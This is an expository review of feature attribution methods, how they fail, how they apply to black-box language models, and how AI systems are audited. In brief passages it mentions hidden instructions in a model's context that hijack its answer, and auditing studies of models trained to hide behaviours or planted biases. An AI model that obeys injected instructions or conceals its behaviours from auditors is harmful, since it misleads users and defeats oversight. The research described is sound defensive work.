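*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it orders every pair of features. Two equally good models can rely on different members of a correlated pair. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when one replaces the other, so it isn't stable. This result concerns comparisons between models, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to a single fixed model.

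Switching to another method that satisfies the same axioms is unlikely to help, because *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions also fail on networks trained in the ordinary way. They trained ten networks on each of eight tabular and image data sets and explained 20 test inputs. One task, *recourse*, was to determine whether changing a feature would move the prediction in the desired direction. The other, identifying *spurious features*, was to determine whether the model's output near the input depends on a feature it shouldn't use.

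SHAP and integrated gradients often did about as well as random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, did better on some data sets but not all. Each network was retrained ten times, so these failures probably didn't come from one unlucky training run, though 20 inputs is a small sample of any data set.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attributions with direct interventions inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They trained classifiers on these features to predict whether a film review was positive, then explained the classifiers' outputs.

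The features' real effects were measured by increasing each of 116 features inside the language model and recording how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects.

| Score | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
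| Weight, linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural-network classifier | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, neural-network classifier | 0.28 | −0.05 |

SHAP and integrated gradients gave some information about which features had large effects, but none about the direction of those effects. Only the correlations of 0.26 or more in the table remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

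The linear classifier's weights did predict direction, because each weight is the model's slope for one feature. A SHAP value is that weight times the feature's distance from its baseline average. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the SHAP values over many sentences. If those sentences resemble the baseline sentences, the distances nearly cancel, and the sign of the average is mostly chance. Attributions for single sentences predicted direction somewhat better. Among active features, their correlation with direction averaged 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network.

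The attribution methods agreed with one another much more than with the measured effects. On the neural-network classifier, the correlations among SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. This is more evidence that agreement among methods is not a sign of correctness.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, the attributions scored 0.792 at identifying the features whose activity had changed, where guessing would score 0.5. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the score was only 0.520.

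The attribution methods are only partly responsible for the mismatch, though, because they explained a classifier, while the interventions measured the language model's own choice of words. Even a perfect explanation of the classifier could miss how the language model uses a feature.

### Gradients and finite differences

The gradient at an input depends only on the function immediately around that input, so changes to the model far away can't affect it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can succeed on this task where SHAP and integrated gradients fail. In the example, the gradient is +3 for f and −0.5 for g, both in the right direction.

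The gradient has the opposite weakness, because it may describe too small a region. The function 3x + 0.01·sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of the rising line 3x, but its slope varies between −7 and 13 and is negative at about 40% of inputs. A *finite difference* avoids this problem by comparing the outputs at two points a stated distance apart. Over a step of 0.1, the function's output always rises by between 0.28 and 0.32.

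SmoothGrad also averages out such ripples if its noise is wide enough, but the result depends on the width chosen. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that the sign of the gradient in integrated gradients can likewise depend on the amount of perturbation, so a negative sign needn't mean a negative contribution. The paper favors squared gradients for this reason. Squaring stops positive and negative values from cancelling but also removes the direction, which the user asked about here.

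*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) argues for replacing derivatives with *forward differences*, f(x + h) − f(x), where h is a change the user chooses and can involve several features at once. The paper also measures how straight the function is between x and x + h. The measure compares the function's squared distance from the straight line joining the two endpoints with its squared distance from its own average. A value of 1 means the function is straight, and a value below 0 means the line describes it worse than a constant would.

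For 2x² − x, starting at x = 1, the results are:

| Change in x | Slope times change | Actual change in output | Straightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.1 | +0.30 | +0.32 | 0.998 |
| 1 to 2 | +3 | +5 | 0.94 |
| 1 to −1 | −6 | +2 | −2.1 |

In the last row, the output first falls and then rises above its starting value. The forward difference of +2 is correct for someone who can make the whole change at once, but someone who stops halfway gets an output of 0. The user can take the low straightness value as a warning of this. The software package *fmeffects* (2023) calculates both measures.

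A Shapley value can also become a finite difference if the baseline is close to the input. With 0.9 as the only baseline, the attribution at x = 1 is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, and dividing by the distance of 0.1 gives 2.8. The theorem no longer applies, because the baseline lies within the neighbourhood.

*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) uses single reference cases to explain house prices. It checks whether attributions have the expected direction: more floor area should raise the price, and more traffic noise should lower it. Comparing pairs of homes gave the expected direction more often than the other Shapley methods did for all three features tested. However, the expectations came from common sense about houses rather than from changing the inputs and querying the model. If the model had learned something odd about traffic noise, an explanation that reported it correctly would score worse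 on this test.

### Querying the model for a stated task

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. For the question about a small rise in a feature, the procedure might be:

1. Decide which features may change, how far they may change, and what counts as a yes.
2. Draw inputs from that neighbourhood.
3. Query the model on each of them.
4. Answer from the outputs, for example by comparing the average when the feature is higher with the average when it is lower.

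Varying one feature at a time takes few queries. One query on each side of the input gives a finite difference, so 20 features take 40 queries. A few more queries per feature would show whether the output changes nonlinearly within the neighbourhood.

When features change together, the number of queries that Bilodeau and colleagues need for a guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features it is about 20,000, a tenth of the 200,000 that KernelSHAP would need for the chain of credit models. But with 20 features, testing every combination of a lower, current and higher value for each would take about 3.5 billion queries.

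Some questions about many features can be answered without testing every combination. About 10,000 random queries are enough to estimate the share of the neighbourhood where the output is higher than at the input, with a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, however many features there are. But such a sample can easily miss a rare combination that lowers the output. Ruling out every exception takes either far more queries or some knowledge of how fast the output can change.

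Direct queries can also produce unrealistic inputs when features are correlated, although using small changes reduces this problem. If the model returns only "approve" or "refuse", most small changes do not alter the output. Each answer applies only to the question asked, so a different neighbourhood needs new queries.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, follow the same advice. They score the internal parts of a language model and train the scores so that keeping only the highest-scoring parts preserves a behaviour chosen by the user. They give two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply. Only the order of the scores matters, so the scores need not sum to any particular total. More importantly, the training optimises the user's task directly.

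The second reason is stronger, because a method can fall outside the theorem's conditions and still be inaccurate. The approach requires a training run and access to the model's internals, so someone who can only send queries can't use it.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a guarantee for all models in a rich class, but it doesn't give the failure rate for the models people train. An attribution may still indicate direction well in a particular application. For example, if a user knows that a model adds up its features' effects and that its output always rises or always falls with one feature, comparing that feature's attributions at a value above the baseline average and at a value below it could show whether the output rises or falls. But the user's knowledge of the model doesn't come from the attribution.

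Trained networks may also be smoother than the functions in the proof. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, examine how much it helps to know such properties of a model. They start with all the functions the model could be, given what the user already knows, and keep those that match the prediction. An explanation is *informative* if it narrows this set to one that is less able to fit random labels, so merely excluding a few functions isn't enough.

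By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. It remains uninformative if the user knows only that the function stays close to a straight line, because the function could still have ripples like those in the earlier example. It becomes informative once there are limits on how steep the function can be and how fast its slope can change.

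A limit of this kind shows how far a gradient can be trusted. If the slope at the input is s and can change by at most b per unit, the gradient correctly predicts whether the output rises or falls for any step shorter than 2s/b. For 2x² − x at x = 1, s is 3 and b is 4, so lowering x by less than 1.5 must lower the output. The step can't be any longer here, because at x = −0.5 the output is back to 1.

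Smoothness helps Shapley values less on this question. The function 2x² − x is smooth, but its attribution still has the wrong sign. Günther and colleagues find that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, and informative if the depth is limited and there are enough data points. A deep tree can isolate each data point in a tiny leaf. The SHAP values depend on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with the case, so the tree can produce the given SHAP values and still fit almost any labels elsewhere. SHAP is also uninformative for sums of one-feature trees of any depth. But even an explanation that counts as informative may only reveal something about the average output, without answering whether a small rise in one feature helps.

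An outsider usually can't confirm that a network is smooth enough. Queries can find places where the slope changes too fast, but a finite number of queries can't prove that there are none. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose a limit on how fast the slope changes, or state a region around the input in which the explanation changes only slowly. They prove that a gradient with such a region is informative even without a limit on how fast the slope changes elsewhere, as long as the slopes are bounded.

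The −0.5 correctly describes a prediction half a unit below average, so in this case it is fair to object that the attribution answers a different question and shouldn't be tested on this one. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to statistics such as the mean, which summarise something complicated and are useful only if people know what question they answer. In their view, counterfactuals and anchors meet this requirement but attributions generally don't, because many methods claim to measure which features are "important" and give very different answers. The question is clear, at least, for a complete method with one feature. With several features, the user also has to understand how the method divides the difference among them.

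The objection does not settle the matter, because some users depart from the intended question and read the sign of an attribution as the direction in which the output would move if the feature changed. *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026), which applies SHAP to a neural network for atmospheric processes, suggests that the signs may indicate how outputs respond when a feature changes in a given direction. The paper also describes a more careful measure, which multiplies each SHAP value by the sign of the input's deviation and averages the products over many cases.

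This correction works for straight lines and can give the right overall direction for curves. For 2x² − x over the baseline range, the measure is −0.75 and the average slope is −1. But at x = 1 alone, the product is −0.5 even though the output rises with x there.

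## A language model reached only through its interface

Many people use large language models that they can query but not inspect. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers are often in the same position, and that competition is making companies less transparent. Model-agnostic methods suit this situation, but a prompt differs from a row in a lender's table in several ways.

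The user first has to decide what counts as a feature, which could be a word, a sentence or a whole document. Removing a feature can leave text that nobody would write. In "Her acting never fails to impress", deleting "acting" breaks the grammar, while deleting "never" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning. Some methods replace the feature with a mask marker instead, but if the model wasn't trained on such markers, the marker itself may affect the output.

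The explanation methods require a numerical output, but a language model returns text. If the interface can score text that the user supplies, the usual choice is the probability of the original answer given the shortened prompt. If the interface returns only text, the user can measure how similar the new answer is to the original or check whether it is correct. These scores can disagree because a model may state the same fact in different words.

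Most interfaces draw each answer at random from the likely ones, which adds noise. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, and a user removes a sentence that has no effect. Even with 100 answers to each prompt, the success rates with and without the sentence will typically differ by around 5 percentage points. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some Shapley axioms can fail as a result. For example, the useless sentence gets nonzero credit. Saving one score per prompt and reusing it restores completeness, but the useless sentence still gets nonzero credit because of the noise.

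### Two documents with the same fact

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and a search tool adds two documents to the prompt. The score is 1 if the model gives the right year and 0 if it doesn't. Each document might state the year. Or one might say that the bridge opened in the year a certain mayor took office, and the other might say when the mayor took office. Or the model may have learned the answer in training and can answer correctly without either document.

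| | Either document is enough | Both are needed | Neither is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with no document, one, and both | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Credit to each for removing it alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Credit to each for adding it alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Interaction between them | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Removing one document at a time gives the same result in the first and last columns, but deleting every document with zero credit would lose the answer in the first case and keep it in the last. Shapley values separate those two cases but can't distinguish documents that duplicate each other from documents that complement each other. The interaction, the pair calculation used earlier for sums, does distinguish them because it is negative for duplicates and positive for complements.

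*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calculates Shapley values for retrieved documents. It notes that documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap, and that calculating exact values is feasible only for a few documents.

### Scoring answers by their words

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, present a method that needs only text from the interface:

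1. Send the full prompt and keep the answer.
2. Send every version of the prompt with one word missing, and a random sample of versions with more words missing.
3. Score each new answer by how closely its words match those of the original answer, giving rare words more weight.
4. For each word in the prompt, subtract the average score without it from the average score with it.
5. Rescale the results.

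Step 4 leaves out the Shapley weights, so it doesn't compute Shapley values, despite the method's name. If an answer needs document A and at least one of the duplicates B and C, as in the loan rule, the method run over all eight combinations gives A, B and C shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while their Shapley values are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

Matching words is also a crude way to compare answers. "The loan was approved" and "The loan was not approved" have a similarity of 0.89 by word counts, so an input word that reverses the decision could receive a low importance score.

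In one test, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and compared the scores of the inserted words with those of the original words. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a language model rated the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Since random scores should show no gap, part of the 0.033 may be due to chance. In another test, adding random combinations to the one-word deletions clearly improved accuracy only when the sample reached about 40% of all combinations, which is more than 400,000 queries for a 20-word prompt.

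### Random deletions and a short formula

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use probabilities instead of matching words. Their method resembles LIME, with the sentences of the context as features:

1. Keep or delete each sentence at random, with equal chance.
2. Get the probability of the original answer given the shortened context, and convert it to log-odds.
3. Repeat this 32 to 256 times.
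4. Fit an additive formula with the lasso, which sets most of the weights to zero. The remaining weights are the credits.

The lasso saves queries here, although it made short LIME explanations fail the sum test. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so in one example 32 queries were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98. On question answering and news summaries, with two small open models, the lasso with 32 queries did as well as or better than removing single sentences, and better than methods based on attention weights, gradients or similarity of meaning.

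The method is also useful in security. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took over the model's answer with instructions hidden in the context, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time. For the bridge, though, an additive formula fitted to the 0–1 scores can't show whether either document alone is enough or both are needed. It gives each document 1/2 in both cases, however many queries the user makes.

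### Searching for a few strong interactions

A context of 100 sentences contains about 79 million groups of up to five sentences, far too many to test one by one. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that only a few groups matter. They write the score as a sum of terms, one per group. Each term has a coefficient, which counts as positive if the prompt keeps an even number of the group's members and negative if it keeps an odd number. This is a form of the Fourier transform. For the bridge, the coefficients are:

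| | Constant | First document | Second document | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Both are needed | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 |

Apart from the constant, only the pair's coefficient tells the two cases apart. SPEX finds the large coefficients as follows:

1. Choose deletions in a pattern that sorts the coefficients into buckets and gives the total for each bucket. Since few coefficients are large, many buckets contain only one that matters.
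2. Repeat the pattern with some inputs switched between kept and deleted. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if its group contains an odd number of the switched inputs.
3. Use the sequence of signs to identify the group. The switches follow an error-correcting code, so a few signs that noise has reversed do no harm.
4. Subtract the groups already found from the other buckets and look again.

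SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods, because the number of queries it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. It predicted the effect of random deletions up to 20% better than methods that give each input a single score. In one question with 128 sentences of context, its strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) cautions that the tests cover only a handful of data sets. It also notes that annotators listed the supporting facts without indicating how they combine, so agreement with them doesn't confirm that SPEX found the right combinations.

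Kang and colleagues also used SPEX on a puzzle that GPT-4o mini, a closed model, got wrong 92.1% of the time. The puzzle changes the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the people on the track and there is no reason to pull the lever. SHAP gave the most negative credits to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction among those two words together with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original problem. This is plausible, but the interaction shows only that the four words together count against the right answer. Rewording the puzzle without them would test the idea directly.

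*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of queries about tenfold. It relies on the finding that strong interactions usually contain smaller strong ones. Removing one member from a top-ranked group leaves another top-ranked group more than 80% of the time. Boosted trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains them on the scores from random deletions, then extracts the coefficients from the trees without further queries. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' predictive accuracy.

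The shortcut can fail when a group of inputs interacts but no smaller group within it has an effect. In the earlier model that returns 1 if exactly one of two switches is on, the pair has a large coefficient and each switch alone has a coefficient of zero. Splitting on either switch first doesn't improve a tree's predictions, so the tree may miss the pair.

| Method | What the interface must return | Queries for 100 inputs |
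|---|---|---|
| Removing one input at a time | Text or probabilities | 101 |
| TokenSHAP | Text | At least 101 |
| ContextCite | Probability of a given answer | 32 to 256 |
| ProxySPEX | A score, usually from probabilities | About 1,300 to 5,300 |
| SPEX | A score, usually from probabilities | About 20,000 |

With a context of 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), an explanation that takes 20,000 queries uses up to 200 million tokens. This might be worth the money for investigating a serious failure, but not for explaining every answer.

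### Better Shapley estimates from the same queries

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* shows that Shapley values depend only on the odd part of the score for each set of kept inputs. The odd part is half the difference between that score and the score for the opposite set, which contains the inputs left out. The even part, which is half the sum of the two scores, has no effect, so half of the information in the scores is irrelevant to Shapley values.

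For the bridge, the difference between keeping both documents and its opposite, keeping neither, is 1 whether either document alone is enough or both are needed. The difference between keeping only the first and its opposite, keeping only the second, is 0 in both cases. The two cases therefore have the same odd part and the same Shapley values.

This also explains why estimators such as KernelSHAP work better when they query each combination together with its opposite, which removes the even part from the fit. The new estimator, OddSHAP, uses ProxySPEX to find important groups with an odd number of members, then fits a formula to those groups and the single inputs. With about 100 queries per input, it had the best average rank among 11 estimators on eight problems.

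Only one of the eight problems involved a language model, a small one with a 14-word input. On that problem, OddSHAP's squared error was 40% lower than an improved KernelSHAP's, but another estimator did slightly better. A method that ignores interactions among five or more inputs did well on several tree models, but its error on the language model was about 35 times OddSHAP's. Assumptions that reduce the number of queries needed for tabular data may therefore not hold for text.

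In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) avoid querying the language model when explaining an answer. They train a surrogate on recorded prompts and answers, then use it to train a small network that estimates how much each sentence of a prompt influences a chosen sentence of the answer. As with emulators of simulations, the quality of the explanations depends on how well the surrogate imitates the model.

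### The effect of wording

Deleting a sentence changes a prompt's form as well as its content, and form alone can greatly affect a model's score. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which changes to spacing, capital letters or separators had this effect. In tests of 20 models on 39 tasks, paraphrasing the instructions changed which models ranked highest. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 percentage points higher with the best prompt than with the worst.

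*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats the language model as a mathematical function and explains prompt sensitivity with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a change in output from the function's slopes. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), Qin, Wang and colleagues split the output score into interactions among inputs and measured how these changed after small edits to the prompt. They tested 50 open models and found that fine-tuning, larger size, dense architectures and worked examples in the prompt all reduced the changes, mainly in interactions among a few inputs.

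A user who explains one prompt therefore can't assume that the credits hold for a paraphrase. The user could repeat the explanation for several paraphrases to see which credits persist, but this would take several times as many queries.

### From the document or from memory

A credit of zero is especially hard to interpret when the model may have learned the answer in training. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three open models on a set of cybersecurity texts and compared how four attribution methods ranked passages before and after training. The rankings changed a great deal, with an overlap of 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. They then tried to use the credits to distinguish passages in the training texts from new ones. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

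Trinh and colleagues consider the changed rankings a fault, because a passage supports the answer whether or not the model has already learned it. But if the retrained model no longer needs the passage, a lower credit describes that model correctly. A stronger objection is that the credits don't separate the two sources, so readers may take a low credit to mean that a passage is irrelevant.

They also found that common tests favour methods built the same way as the test. ContextCite did very well at predicting the effect of random deletions, which is close to what it is fitted to do. When the test was whether the top passages let the model answer correctly, another method, TracLLM, came first in seven of nine comparisons.

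In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested directly whether a model's answer came from the retrieved passages or from memory. They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the answer contained the false fact, they attributed it to the passages, and if it contained the original, to memory. In six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of testable claims came from memory. In the four largest models, at least 89% of the claims from memory still cited a passage.

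Attribution methods could barely detect such claims. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ContextCite scored 0.507 on the one model Abbas and colleagues tested it on, and removing one passage at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67 across all six models. Comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed word with and without the passages scored 0.79 on average. However, this comparison mostly measures whether the model could have answered from memory rather than whether it did, and it requires probabilities that closed models don't expose.

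The substitution needs only text, so anyone with access to the interface can try it. A query designed for the question works better than a general-purpose credit, as it did for the question about a small rise in one feature. The result depends on the edit, however. In one model, the share of claims from memory was 4.6% when the false date was a few years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest model gave both dates and objected to the source, which fits neither category.

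### Queries and internals in an audit

All these methods describe how an answer depends on a prompt, but because they are implementation-invariant, they can't reveal the internal steps that produced the answer. For example, an interaction among four words is a property of the function the network computes, and doesn't show where or how the network combines those words.

Someone with access to a model's internals can apply the same algorithms to its components. In Llama-3.1-8B, Butler and colleagues switched off combinations of attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and measured the model's accuracy on history questions. ProxySPEX was better than an additive formula at choosing which heads to keep. They also found that interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in later layers, which prompts alone could not have revealed.

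Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than query access. A finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none. The auditor's choice of prompts biases the results, and a developer who knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. They add that black-box explanations often fail to identify cause and effect, and that a model's own account of its reasoning tends to be unfaithful.

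Casper and colleagues' main example is an auditor who wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to the user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples. With access to internals, the auditor can train a classifier to detect the user's politics from the network's activity. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt in this way, though another classifier might still succeed. Auditors who can fine-tune the model can also check whether a harmful ability returns after a little extra training. Casper and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by letting auditors run their analyses through a special interface or on the developer's premises, without copying the weights.

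*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an audit because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model, and shows how the system would behave in practice. This argument is compatible with the case for more access, and the paper also discusses when audits need it.

Later experiments tested whether access to a model's internals helps auditors find hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI investigator tools for examining models that researchers had trained to hide certain behaviours. The investigator succeeded most often with black-box tools that organised the prompting for it. In one group of models, tools that read internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but in another they made almost no difference.

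The benefit of access to internals also depends on what is hidden in the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) used medical models with planted biases. All three internal tools helped to uncover racial bias, but one, which alters the model's internal activity, made it harder to uncover age bias. A poor tool can waste an investigator's limited time or mislead them, even though access to internals can't reduce the information available. Black-box audits worked best on models whose outputs often stated the bias.

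*Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that such results depend on how researchers planted the behaviour, and may not apply to behaviours that arise in ordinary training. It instead measures whether a tool helps to predict how a model's behaviour changes when the prompt changes. The experiments with planted behaviours also do not test the strongest argument of Casper and colleagues, because they measure how often an auditor finds a behaviour that is present, while a regulator may need evidence that a dangerous one is absent.
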